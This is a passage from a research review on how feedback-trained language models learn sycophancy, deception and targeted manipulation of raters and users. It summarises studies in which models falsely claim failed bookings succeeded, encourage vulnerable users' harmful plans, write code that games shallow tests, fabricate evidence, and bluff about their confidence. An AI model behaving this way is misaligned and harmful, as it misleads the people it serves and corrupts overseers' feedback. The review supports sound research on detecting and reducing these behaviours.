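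Dandekar and colleagues also recommend showing raters how a system really behaves, but warn that a developer could use the same technique to manipulate them. Showing only the car's best drives would also change ratings, so the researchers recommend choosing examples that represent its usual driving.

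## What have language models trained on feedback learned to do to the people who rate them?

The calculations in the previous section predict that training on ratings can reward a system for making its work look better than it is. Researchers have since found this in language models. Early studies looked at chatbots that agreed with people too readily and models that defended wrong answers convincingly. Later studies examined whether a model can learn which people are easiest to mislead.

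### Agreement and false confidence

Sycophancy means moving an answer towards what the user already believes or wants to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five chatbots they tested (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether raters encourage models to match users' views, researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

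They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with her to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. (The researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably do worse.)

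Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced other forms. Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid 45 people to judge the results, allowing 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. The judges approved of the work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3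 points.

The reward for programs helps explain this. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and partly wrong but still passed the tests people thought of. The question-answering model learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. The time limits probably made people easier to mislead, but developers usually collect ratings under time pressure too.

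### Learning which users to mislead

The models trained by Wen and colleagues had no information about the individual who would judge them, so they could learn only what worked on people in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can get such information from the conversation, because the user is also the rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot does with this information.

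They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. A training method called KTO then made replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and this continued until its ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

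| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking | A successful booking, though the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error | To claim success, discourage the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more of them tried it |
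| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree even with extreme views |

The booking assistant resembles the one in the previous section that hid a failed CUDA installation. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though KTO could only reinforce replies the chatbot happened to produce. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

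In these runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so they repeated the therapy runs with only some vulnerable users. Background notes in the prompt implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also responded differently to two prompts that differed only in the user's character traits.

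A calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns the reverse. A chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart averages 1 by encouraging vulnerable users and giving everyone else sound advice. This advantage shrinks as the vulnerable group gets smaller, but remains above zero as long as the group exists.

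The chatbot had therefore learned a human model in this report's sense. It replied differently to the two kinds of user because they gave different ratings. Losey and Sadigh had to tell their plate-carrying robot whether to expect a trusting human, whereas the chatbot learned from the ratings which users to treat differently. Williams and colleagues got the same result when the notes didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible, so other cues that went with the same ratings were enough.

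The objective still determined how the chatbot used this ability. If its reward had depended on users' welfare, it could have learned to take extra care with the same 2%.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

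They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

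Standard tests couldn't distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2% of users from the original model, as would be expected if the tests don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Reading the chatbot's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

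### What simulated users leave unproved

Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users, partly because encouraging real people to take drugs would be unethical. Their results therefore can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, or whether those people's messages would identify them as clearly as the background notes did. The researchers reply that even a tiny minority would be enough. That resolves the question of numbers, but a chatbot would still have to recognise those people to target them. The researchers also concede that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. Wen and colleagues' study supports the broader claim that training on feedback can teach models to mislead real people, but it didn't test targeting.

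### The GPT-4o update

A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

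The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so its account is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. The account does not show that the model targeted particular users.

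OpenAI's checks before the release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up ratings and other measures. Other tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

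### Rating advice after seeing the result

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Liang and colleagues, whose shopping adviser appeared in the previous section, tried to solve this problem by showing raters a simulated outcome before they give their ratings.

A customer who rates advice immediately has to predict how her purchase will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that prediction. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the adviser trained with simulated outcomes told her the truth.

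The advisers learned from simulated customers, but Liang and colleagues then tested them with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the advice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
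| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A customer's decision scored −1 if she bought a product that didn't meet her requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 if she bought a suitable product cheaply. People were almost equally satisfied with the two advisers at first, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the outcome is quick and clear. In the booking setting used by Williams and colleagues, a simulated trip to the airport would expose the missing ticket. But the harm in the therapy setting might take years to appear, and the simulation would have to predict it. Hindsight can also fail to reveal that advice not to act was bad. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that an adviser had talked them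 out of a good purchase.

### Do these systems model the user at all?

A model could give a sycophantic answer without predicting the user's reaction or trying to win her approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when models accept a user's false claim, they are giving too much weight to information in the prompt.

In one experiment, four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, were given multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. If the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. However, the models followed the user's unsupported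 claims more often than those of a neutral third party.

In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models followed the user's mistake about as often in both cases, which counts against the idea that they agree in order to please whoever will see the answer. However, both sets of instructions said that the score depended only on being correct, so the test shows less about what the models would do if their score depended on the user's approval.

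Shapira and colleagues also experimented on two smaller models, removing the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The models became less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off appeared between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so some of the suggestions Opus 5 rejected were corrections it should have accepted.

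This account explains factual mistakes well, but not the therapy chatbot, which changed its advice according to the user's character. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that flattering feedback or excessive validation relies on the same mechanism. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also divide sycophancy into separate behaviours. A program reading only the text could barely tell the three kinds they studied apart (57.8% accuracy), but the patterns of activity inside the model were clearly different. These differences don't show that the model represents the user.

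Training could also have taught models to give too much weight to users' claims. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every version with further training dropped answers when a user objected, while models that had only learned to predict text rarely did. Further training included imitating example answers as well as learning from ratings, so the result doesn't show that raters were responsible. But if ratings reward giving in, a model can learn to do it without forming any view of the user.

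An explicit model of the listener can still make a system more persuasive. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to persuade other language models of claims that they initially opposed. One version learned by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for increasing the listener's agreement. The ToMAP version also listed likely objections to its claim, and a separate program estimated from the conversation how far the listener agreed with each one. The table shows how much the listener's agreement rose, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of topics:

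| Persuader | Listener | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The persuader's goal is the same in the last two columns, so comparing them shows what the added information about the listener contributes. It helped in five of the six cases, most reliably with the Qwen2.5 listener, the one both persuaders had trained against. But the Llama 3.2 persuader gained much more from reinforcement learning alone than from the listener model. Feedback can therefore teach a system to persuade without an explicit model of its listener, though adding one usually helps. Han and colleagues' main test used only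 language models as listeners, so it can't show how much the predictor would help with people.

This evidence suggests that ordinary sycophancy about facts doesn't require a model of the user, but that selective targeting does, at least in the limited sense of reacting to signs of how the user will rate the reply. The evidence for targeting comes from one set of trained chatbots interacting with simulated users, so it doesn't show that widely used chatbots represent their users in this way.

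### Tests of manipulation in 2026

In their review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticized research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive it. The 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured effects on people, but it covered manipulation more broadly. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative techniques, as the first section described.

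On questions of public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the instructions asked for one. When the instructions gave the model only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% did. Both versions changed participants' views more than printed-style cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common techniques, but participants who encountered them were less likely to change their minds. Participants were more likely to change their minds if the model cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, so the model may have used fear and guilt with people who were already resisting.

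The model had the most influence over financial decisions and the least over health decisions. When given only a hidden goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about health supplements. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real people. This is a reason for caution about *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios with GPT-4o playing the user. Each model had an objective that the user couldn't see, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models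 aren't necessarily more manipulative.

In CogManip, more manipulation was strongly associated with less resistance from the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89). Akbulut and colleagues, who studied real people, found no such consistent link. The studies define and count manipulation differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But simulated users may give in to obvious pressure that real people would resist, so tests that rely on them could exaggerate how well manipulation works.

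Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether a model that manipulates in one task will do so in another. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios, varying whether the instructions allowed manipulation, how much it was rewarded and how hard it was to succeed without it. In the first five tasks, the models bargained over tokens, argued for false claims before a jury, contributed to a shared fund, sold products that sometimes had defects, and served on a committee, rating candidates while secretly favouring one of them.

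Zaman and colleagues ranked the models on each task, using the runs whose instructions permitted manipulation, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two tasks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of tasks. The model most manipulative in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

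The same changes in conditions also had different effects across the tasks. In bargaining and the shared fund, where models could mislead others about what they would do, the models' behaviour depended mostly on the incentives and what the instructions allowed. In the other three tasks, it depended mostly on difficulty. For example, models selling a product were more misleading when the product was defective and the truth would have lost the sale.

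In the sixth task, the models sorted a user's emails under a hidden instruction to keep certain complaints from her. The Claude model suppressed almost none of these complaints, even when the instructions allowed manipulation, while most of the other models suppressed many. But the Claude model was only average in the debate, sales and committee tasks.

With only six models, each correlation is imprecise. The tasks also measured different things, from how many tokens a model kept for itself to how far it shifted a jury's opinion, which could explain some of the disagreement between rankings. The average of 0.055 therefore doesn't rule out a general tendency to manipulate. But with an average this low, a developer can't use a good result in one of these tasks as evidence that the model will behave well in the others.

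## How does the way users check answers decide whether an assistant flatters or exaggerates?

The language models in the previous section could learn to agree with people because raters rewarded agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that a company might have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic even if agreement itself were not rewarded. In their mathematical model, the company's best policy depends on which answers users check. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best with an assistant that exaggerates. If they check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company can do better with an assistant that flatters.

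### Looking as reliable as advertised

Suppose a company advertises that its model is excellent at graduate-level mathematics. A user who asks the model what a roof repair will cost doesn't know whether it is equally reliable about roofs, so she judges that partly from its answer. The company wants her to think it is, because she will switch to a rival once she is convinced it isn't.

Suppose she expects a bill of £1,000, and the model finds evidence that points to £1,200. The evidence is imperfect, so the best estimate lies between the two figures. Cheng and Reshidi measure a model's precision by how far its honest estimate moves from the user's expectation towards the evidence. A model with a precision of 0.8 would answer £1,160, and one with a precision of 0.5 would answer £1,100. In this example, the company advertises a precision of 0.8, but the model's actual precision on roof repairs,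 called its domain precision, is 0.5.

More precise models therefore tend to give bolder answers, so an answer close to what the user expected is slight evidence that the model is weak on her topic. A company can hide this weakness by training the model to give bolder answers than its evidence supports. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer exaggerated if it is further from the user's expectation than the model's honest estimate is, and sycophantic if it is closer.

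In a well-known 2006 model, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found the opposite, that concern for reputation leads to agreement. The results differ because the sources in their model answer yes or no. If the true answer is yes 70% of the time, a perfect source says yes 70% of the time, but a source that is right only 80% of the time says yes just 62% of the time. The weaker source can look better by saying yes more often, since yes is the answer people already expect.

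Cheng and Reshidi assume that the company commits in advance to a policy for turning honest estimates into answers, and that the user knows this policy. She doesn't know whether an answer came from a weaker model that follows the policy or from a model as precise as advertised, which always gives its honest estimate.

### Three ways to lose credibility

Cheng and Reshidi's first result (Proposition 1) splits the credibility that the company expects to lose into three parts:

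Loss = D(answers) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − t)²] / 2v

Here t is how far the honest estimate is from the user's expectation, r is how far the reported answer is from that expectation, and α is the chance that the user checks the reported answer. E is the average over everything the model might be asked to report.

- The first part, D(answers), measures how much the overall pattern of answers differs from that of a model as precise as advertised. The user sees only one answer, but she knows the policy, so an answer that the weaker model gives too often counts against it.
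- The second part comes from the model's lower precision. When she checks, she finds out how far the answer was from the truth, and even honest answers from the weaker model miss by more. Each check therefore loses the company a fixed amount, D₀, on average.
- The third part comes from distortion. Moving an answer away from the honest estimate makes it miss by even more. The variance v measures how far the truth usually lies from the answers of a model as precise as advertised. The smaller it is, the more a distorted answer stands out.

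These three parts explain why honest answers are never the best policy. The loss from distortion grows with its square, so halving a distortion quarters the loss but only about halves the benefit from the other two parts. A small enough distortion is therefore worthwhile unless the user's checking exactly cancels the benefit at every possible answer, which no pattern of checking can do. The bolder an answer is, the more likely it is to come from the advertised kind of model instead of an honest weaker one, and this advantage grows without limit, but the company loses only D₀ on average when a user checks an honest answer.

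### Checking at a constant rate

If the user checks all answers equally often, the assistant does best by multiplying every honest estimate's distance from her expectation by the same number. If she never checks, that number is √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26, which makes the answers exactly as spread out as the advertised model's would be. The roof estimate then rises from £1,100 to £1,126. If she checks every answer, the number is 1.09 and the estimate is £1,109.

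This is how the loss adds up when she checks every answer:

| Stretch | Pattern of answers | Lower precision | Distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.047 | 0.292 | 0 | 0.339 |
| 1.09 | 0.019 | 0.292 | 0.011 | 0.322 |
| 1.26 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.088 | 0.380 |

Checking makes the larger exaggeration worse than honesty, but the smaller one still pays.

The user in this calculation is a wary human, because she knows the policy and takes it into account. A trusting user would assume that even a weaker model gives its honest estimate. If the company plans for a trusting user instead, its best policy exaggerates much more:

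| How often she checks | Stretch for a wary user | Stretch for a trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.26 | No limit |
| Half the time | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Always | 1.09 | 1.33 |

A bold answer always impresses the trusting user, and if she checks no more than a quarter of answers, the company's risk of exposure never outweighs the benefit of impressing her. The wary user knows how often the weaker model gives bold answers, so once it gives them often enough, they stop helping the company.

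### Checking the surprising answers

Many people might accept an answer that matches what they expected and check one that doesn't more closely. The company can then avoid checks by moving answers towards what the user expects. This incentive counteracts its incentive to exaggerate, and the result depends on how sharply checking increases as answers become more surprising.

With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, the assistant can do best by avoiding checks. If the user checks fewer than about 19% of the answers that match her expectation, and her rate of checking rises steeply enough towards 100% for other answers, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some estimates.

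Cheng and Reshidi illustrate the change with an advertised precision of 0.97 and a domain precision of 0.3. If the user checks a quarter of all answers, the assistant's best policy is to exaggerate every estimate by a factor of 1.19. If she instead never checks answers she expects, and checks more often as answers become more surprising, up to a quarter of the time, its best policy is to move about 85% of estimates towards her view and exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

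Flattery spreads as the advertised precision rises, because a nearly perfect model would hardly ever miss, so each check on a weaker model does more damage. The theory predicts the most flattery when the gap between advertised and actual precision is intermediate. If the model knows almost nothing about a topic, its honest estimates all lie close to the user's expectation, and the company has to exaggerate rather than flatter to hide this. Flattery also disappears when the model is nearly as precise as advertised, because checks then do little harm. Cheng and Reshidi don't test this prediction on real assistants.

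### Bluffing to get the job

Sometimes the assistant's answer determines whether the user checks it. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task to the agent. She has to delegate it to find out whether the agent can do it.

In the main example, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1 to try. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success. The agent knows its chance, 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one, and reports one of these figures. It earns the fee even if it fails. An honest agent reports the true figure, while a strategic one reports whichever earns it the most over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how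 capable it is.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it always claims 85%. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and the user thinks there is an even chance that the agent is honest. Two thirds of the 85% claims she sees are then true, and delegated tasks succeed about 62% of the time, just enough to make delegating worthwhile. If she thought that only 30% of agents were honest, the expected success rate would be 56%, so she would do every task herself and miss out on the honest agents' help.

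Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, even though a strategic agent has a reputation to protect in the first. If the user expected strategic agents to report honestly, she would put any failure down to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent would then bluff, because doing so would not harm its reputation.

When a user delegates only after a confident report, how often the agent bluffs depends on how much she trusts it. If she would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust but a success would not, it bluffs on every hard task only when the current fee is worth more than 85% of the next one, because hard tasks fail 85% of the time. Otherwise it bluffs some of the time, and more often the more she trusts it.

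### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They queried it 4,000 times, varying the user's beliefs and how much the first round counted. On 56% of the hard tasks, it claimed an 85% chance of success, though they had told it the chance was 15%. On easy tasks, it reported the true figure 98% of the time. The researchers had also told the model in the prompt that it was "strategic" and that a strategic agent's report need not be true, so we can't infer from the 56% how often it would bluff without being told this.

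Even so, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. With the greatest weight on the first round and a user who trusted it enough to delegate, its best strategy was always to bluff, but it did so only 72% of the time. Its estimates of what it would earn help explain this. When the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the estimates implied only a 68% chance that she would. When the next round's fee was guaranteed, the model expected less than half of it on average. Its choices followed from its estimates about 95% of the time, so the mistake was mainly in its model of the human, and a version that predicted users more accurately might be less honest.

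The model also bluffed when estimating its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. It also made the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

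### How much it helps to be wary

Arghal and colleagues calculated how much trusting and wary users would lose from the measured bluffing. A trusting user loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A wary user who knows how often the agent bluffs recovers only 29% of that loss, so she still loses about 48% of the possible gains. She can't recover the rest because a confident report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones.

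A wary user with mistaken beliefs about the agents can also do worse than a trusting user. This happened when every agent was strategic but more than 73% of them were highly able, because the wary user turned down too much useful help. The calculation also assumes that neither user ever delegates just to find out how good the agent is.

Flattery can mislead a trusting user even if she reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot her theory and gets back examples chosen to fit it. She treats them as a fair sample of the world and grows more confident in her theory. But the examples depend only on what she already believed, so on average she ends up no closer to the truth.

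They tested this with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and a chatbot supplied the next sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by 2" might see 8-10-12 next. That sequence also fits the true rule, but it would be a surprising coincidence if the chatbot were picking even numbers at random, so she reasonably takes it as support for her guess. Four of the five versions of the chatbot gave these results:

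| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants had no reason to suspect the chatbot was choosing examples to suit them, so the experiment measures the effect on trusting users.

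*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) compares trusting and wary users in simulations. Each user starts with no view either way and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. The chatbot may pick or invent facts to support whatever she has just said. If it always does this and she trusts it, she has a 50% chance of becoming at least 99% sure of something false. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

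Chandra and colleagues found that a user who knows the chatbot might be sycophantic is still at risk, like the judge in the prosecutor example, who knows how the prosecutor works and still convicts innocent people. But her risk is much smaller if her expectations about chatbots are accurate. If she also starts from even odds and reasons correctly, she has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she might meet. Real users may be at greater risk because their expectations may be wrong.

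Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that ordinary users cope better with sycophancy than many researchers expect. They gave 1,510 people some of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first stated their leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or decided without one. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In a separate survey of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that sycophantic advice would push those choices further apart.

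When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. They suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but are misled when there is more than they are used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, so its advice was still informative.

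These findings are compatible with those from the number game because Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared it with unbiased examples. Slanted advice can be better than none and still much worse than honest advice. The decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied were also mostly economic, and they caution that flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

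### Do companies and users behave this way?

Cheng and Reshidi assume that the company cares only about how reliable its model looks. Companies also want people to enjoy using their products, and flattery may help. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models even though the models distorted their judgement. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some flattery without wanting more than they already get.

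This makes it hard to tell which incentive is responsible. A company that wanted its model to look reliable would need a way to measure that, such as whether people keep using it. If people return to models that agree with them, the same measure also rewards agreement directly.

It is reasonable to assume that the company commits to a policy, since it sets the model's general behaviour in training and can't consider each question separately. It is less plausible that users know the policy. According to the United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, participants in the *Science* study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't know how this affects them. Real users may therefore be closer to the trusting user in the roof example, to whom the company exaggerates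 more. Honesty can also fail without commitment, as it does in the Confidence Game, where the agent chooses each report as it goes along.

The direction of the distortion depends most on people's checking habits, and there is little evidence about those. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), about 95% of people said they checked a chatbot's answers sometimes but not always, and 39% said high stakes prompted them to check. On average, respondents were neutral on whether they checked only when something seemed obviously false. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always checked, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant reported checking more when an answer seemed illogical. Neither survey measured whether people check more the further an answer is from what they expected, which is what matters for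 the theory. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research showing that people who trust automation more examine its answers less.

The theory also treats users' checking habits as fixed, but a sensible user might change hers. If answers were honest and she cared only about accuracy, she would have less reason to check a surprising answer than an expected one, because a surprising answer is more likely to come from a precise model. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more often makes sense only if the consequences of being wrong grow quickly enough with the surprise. This might be true for an employee whose manager would blame her for a mistake only if she had departed from the firm's usual practice.
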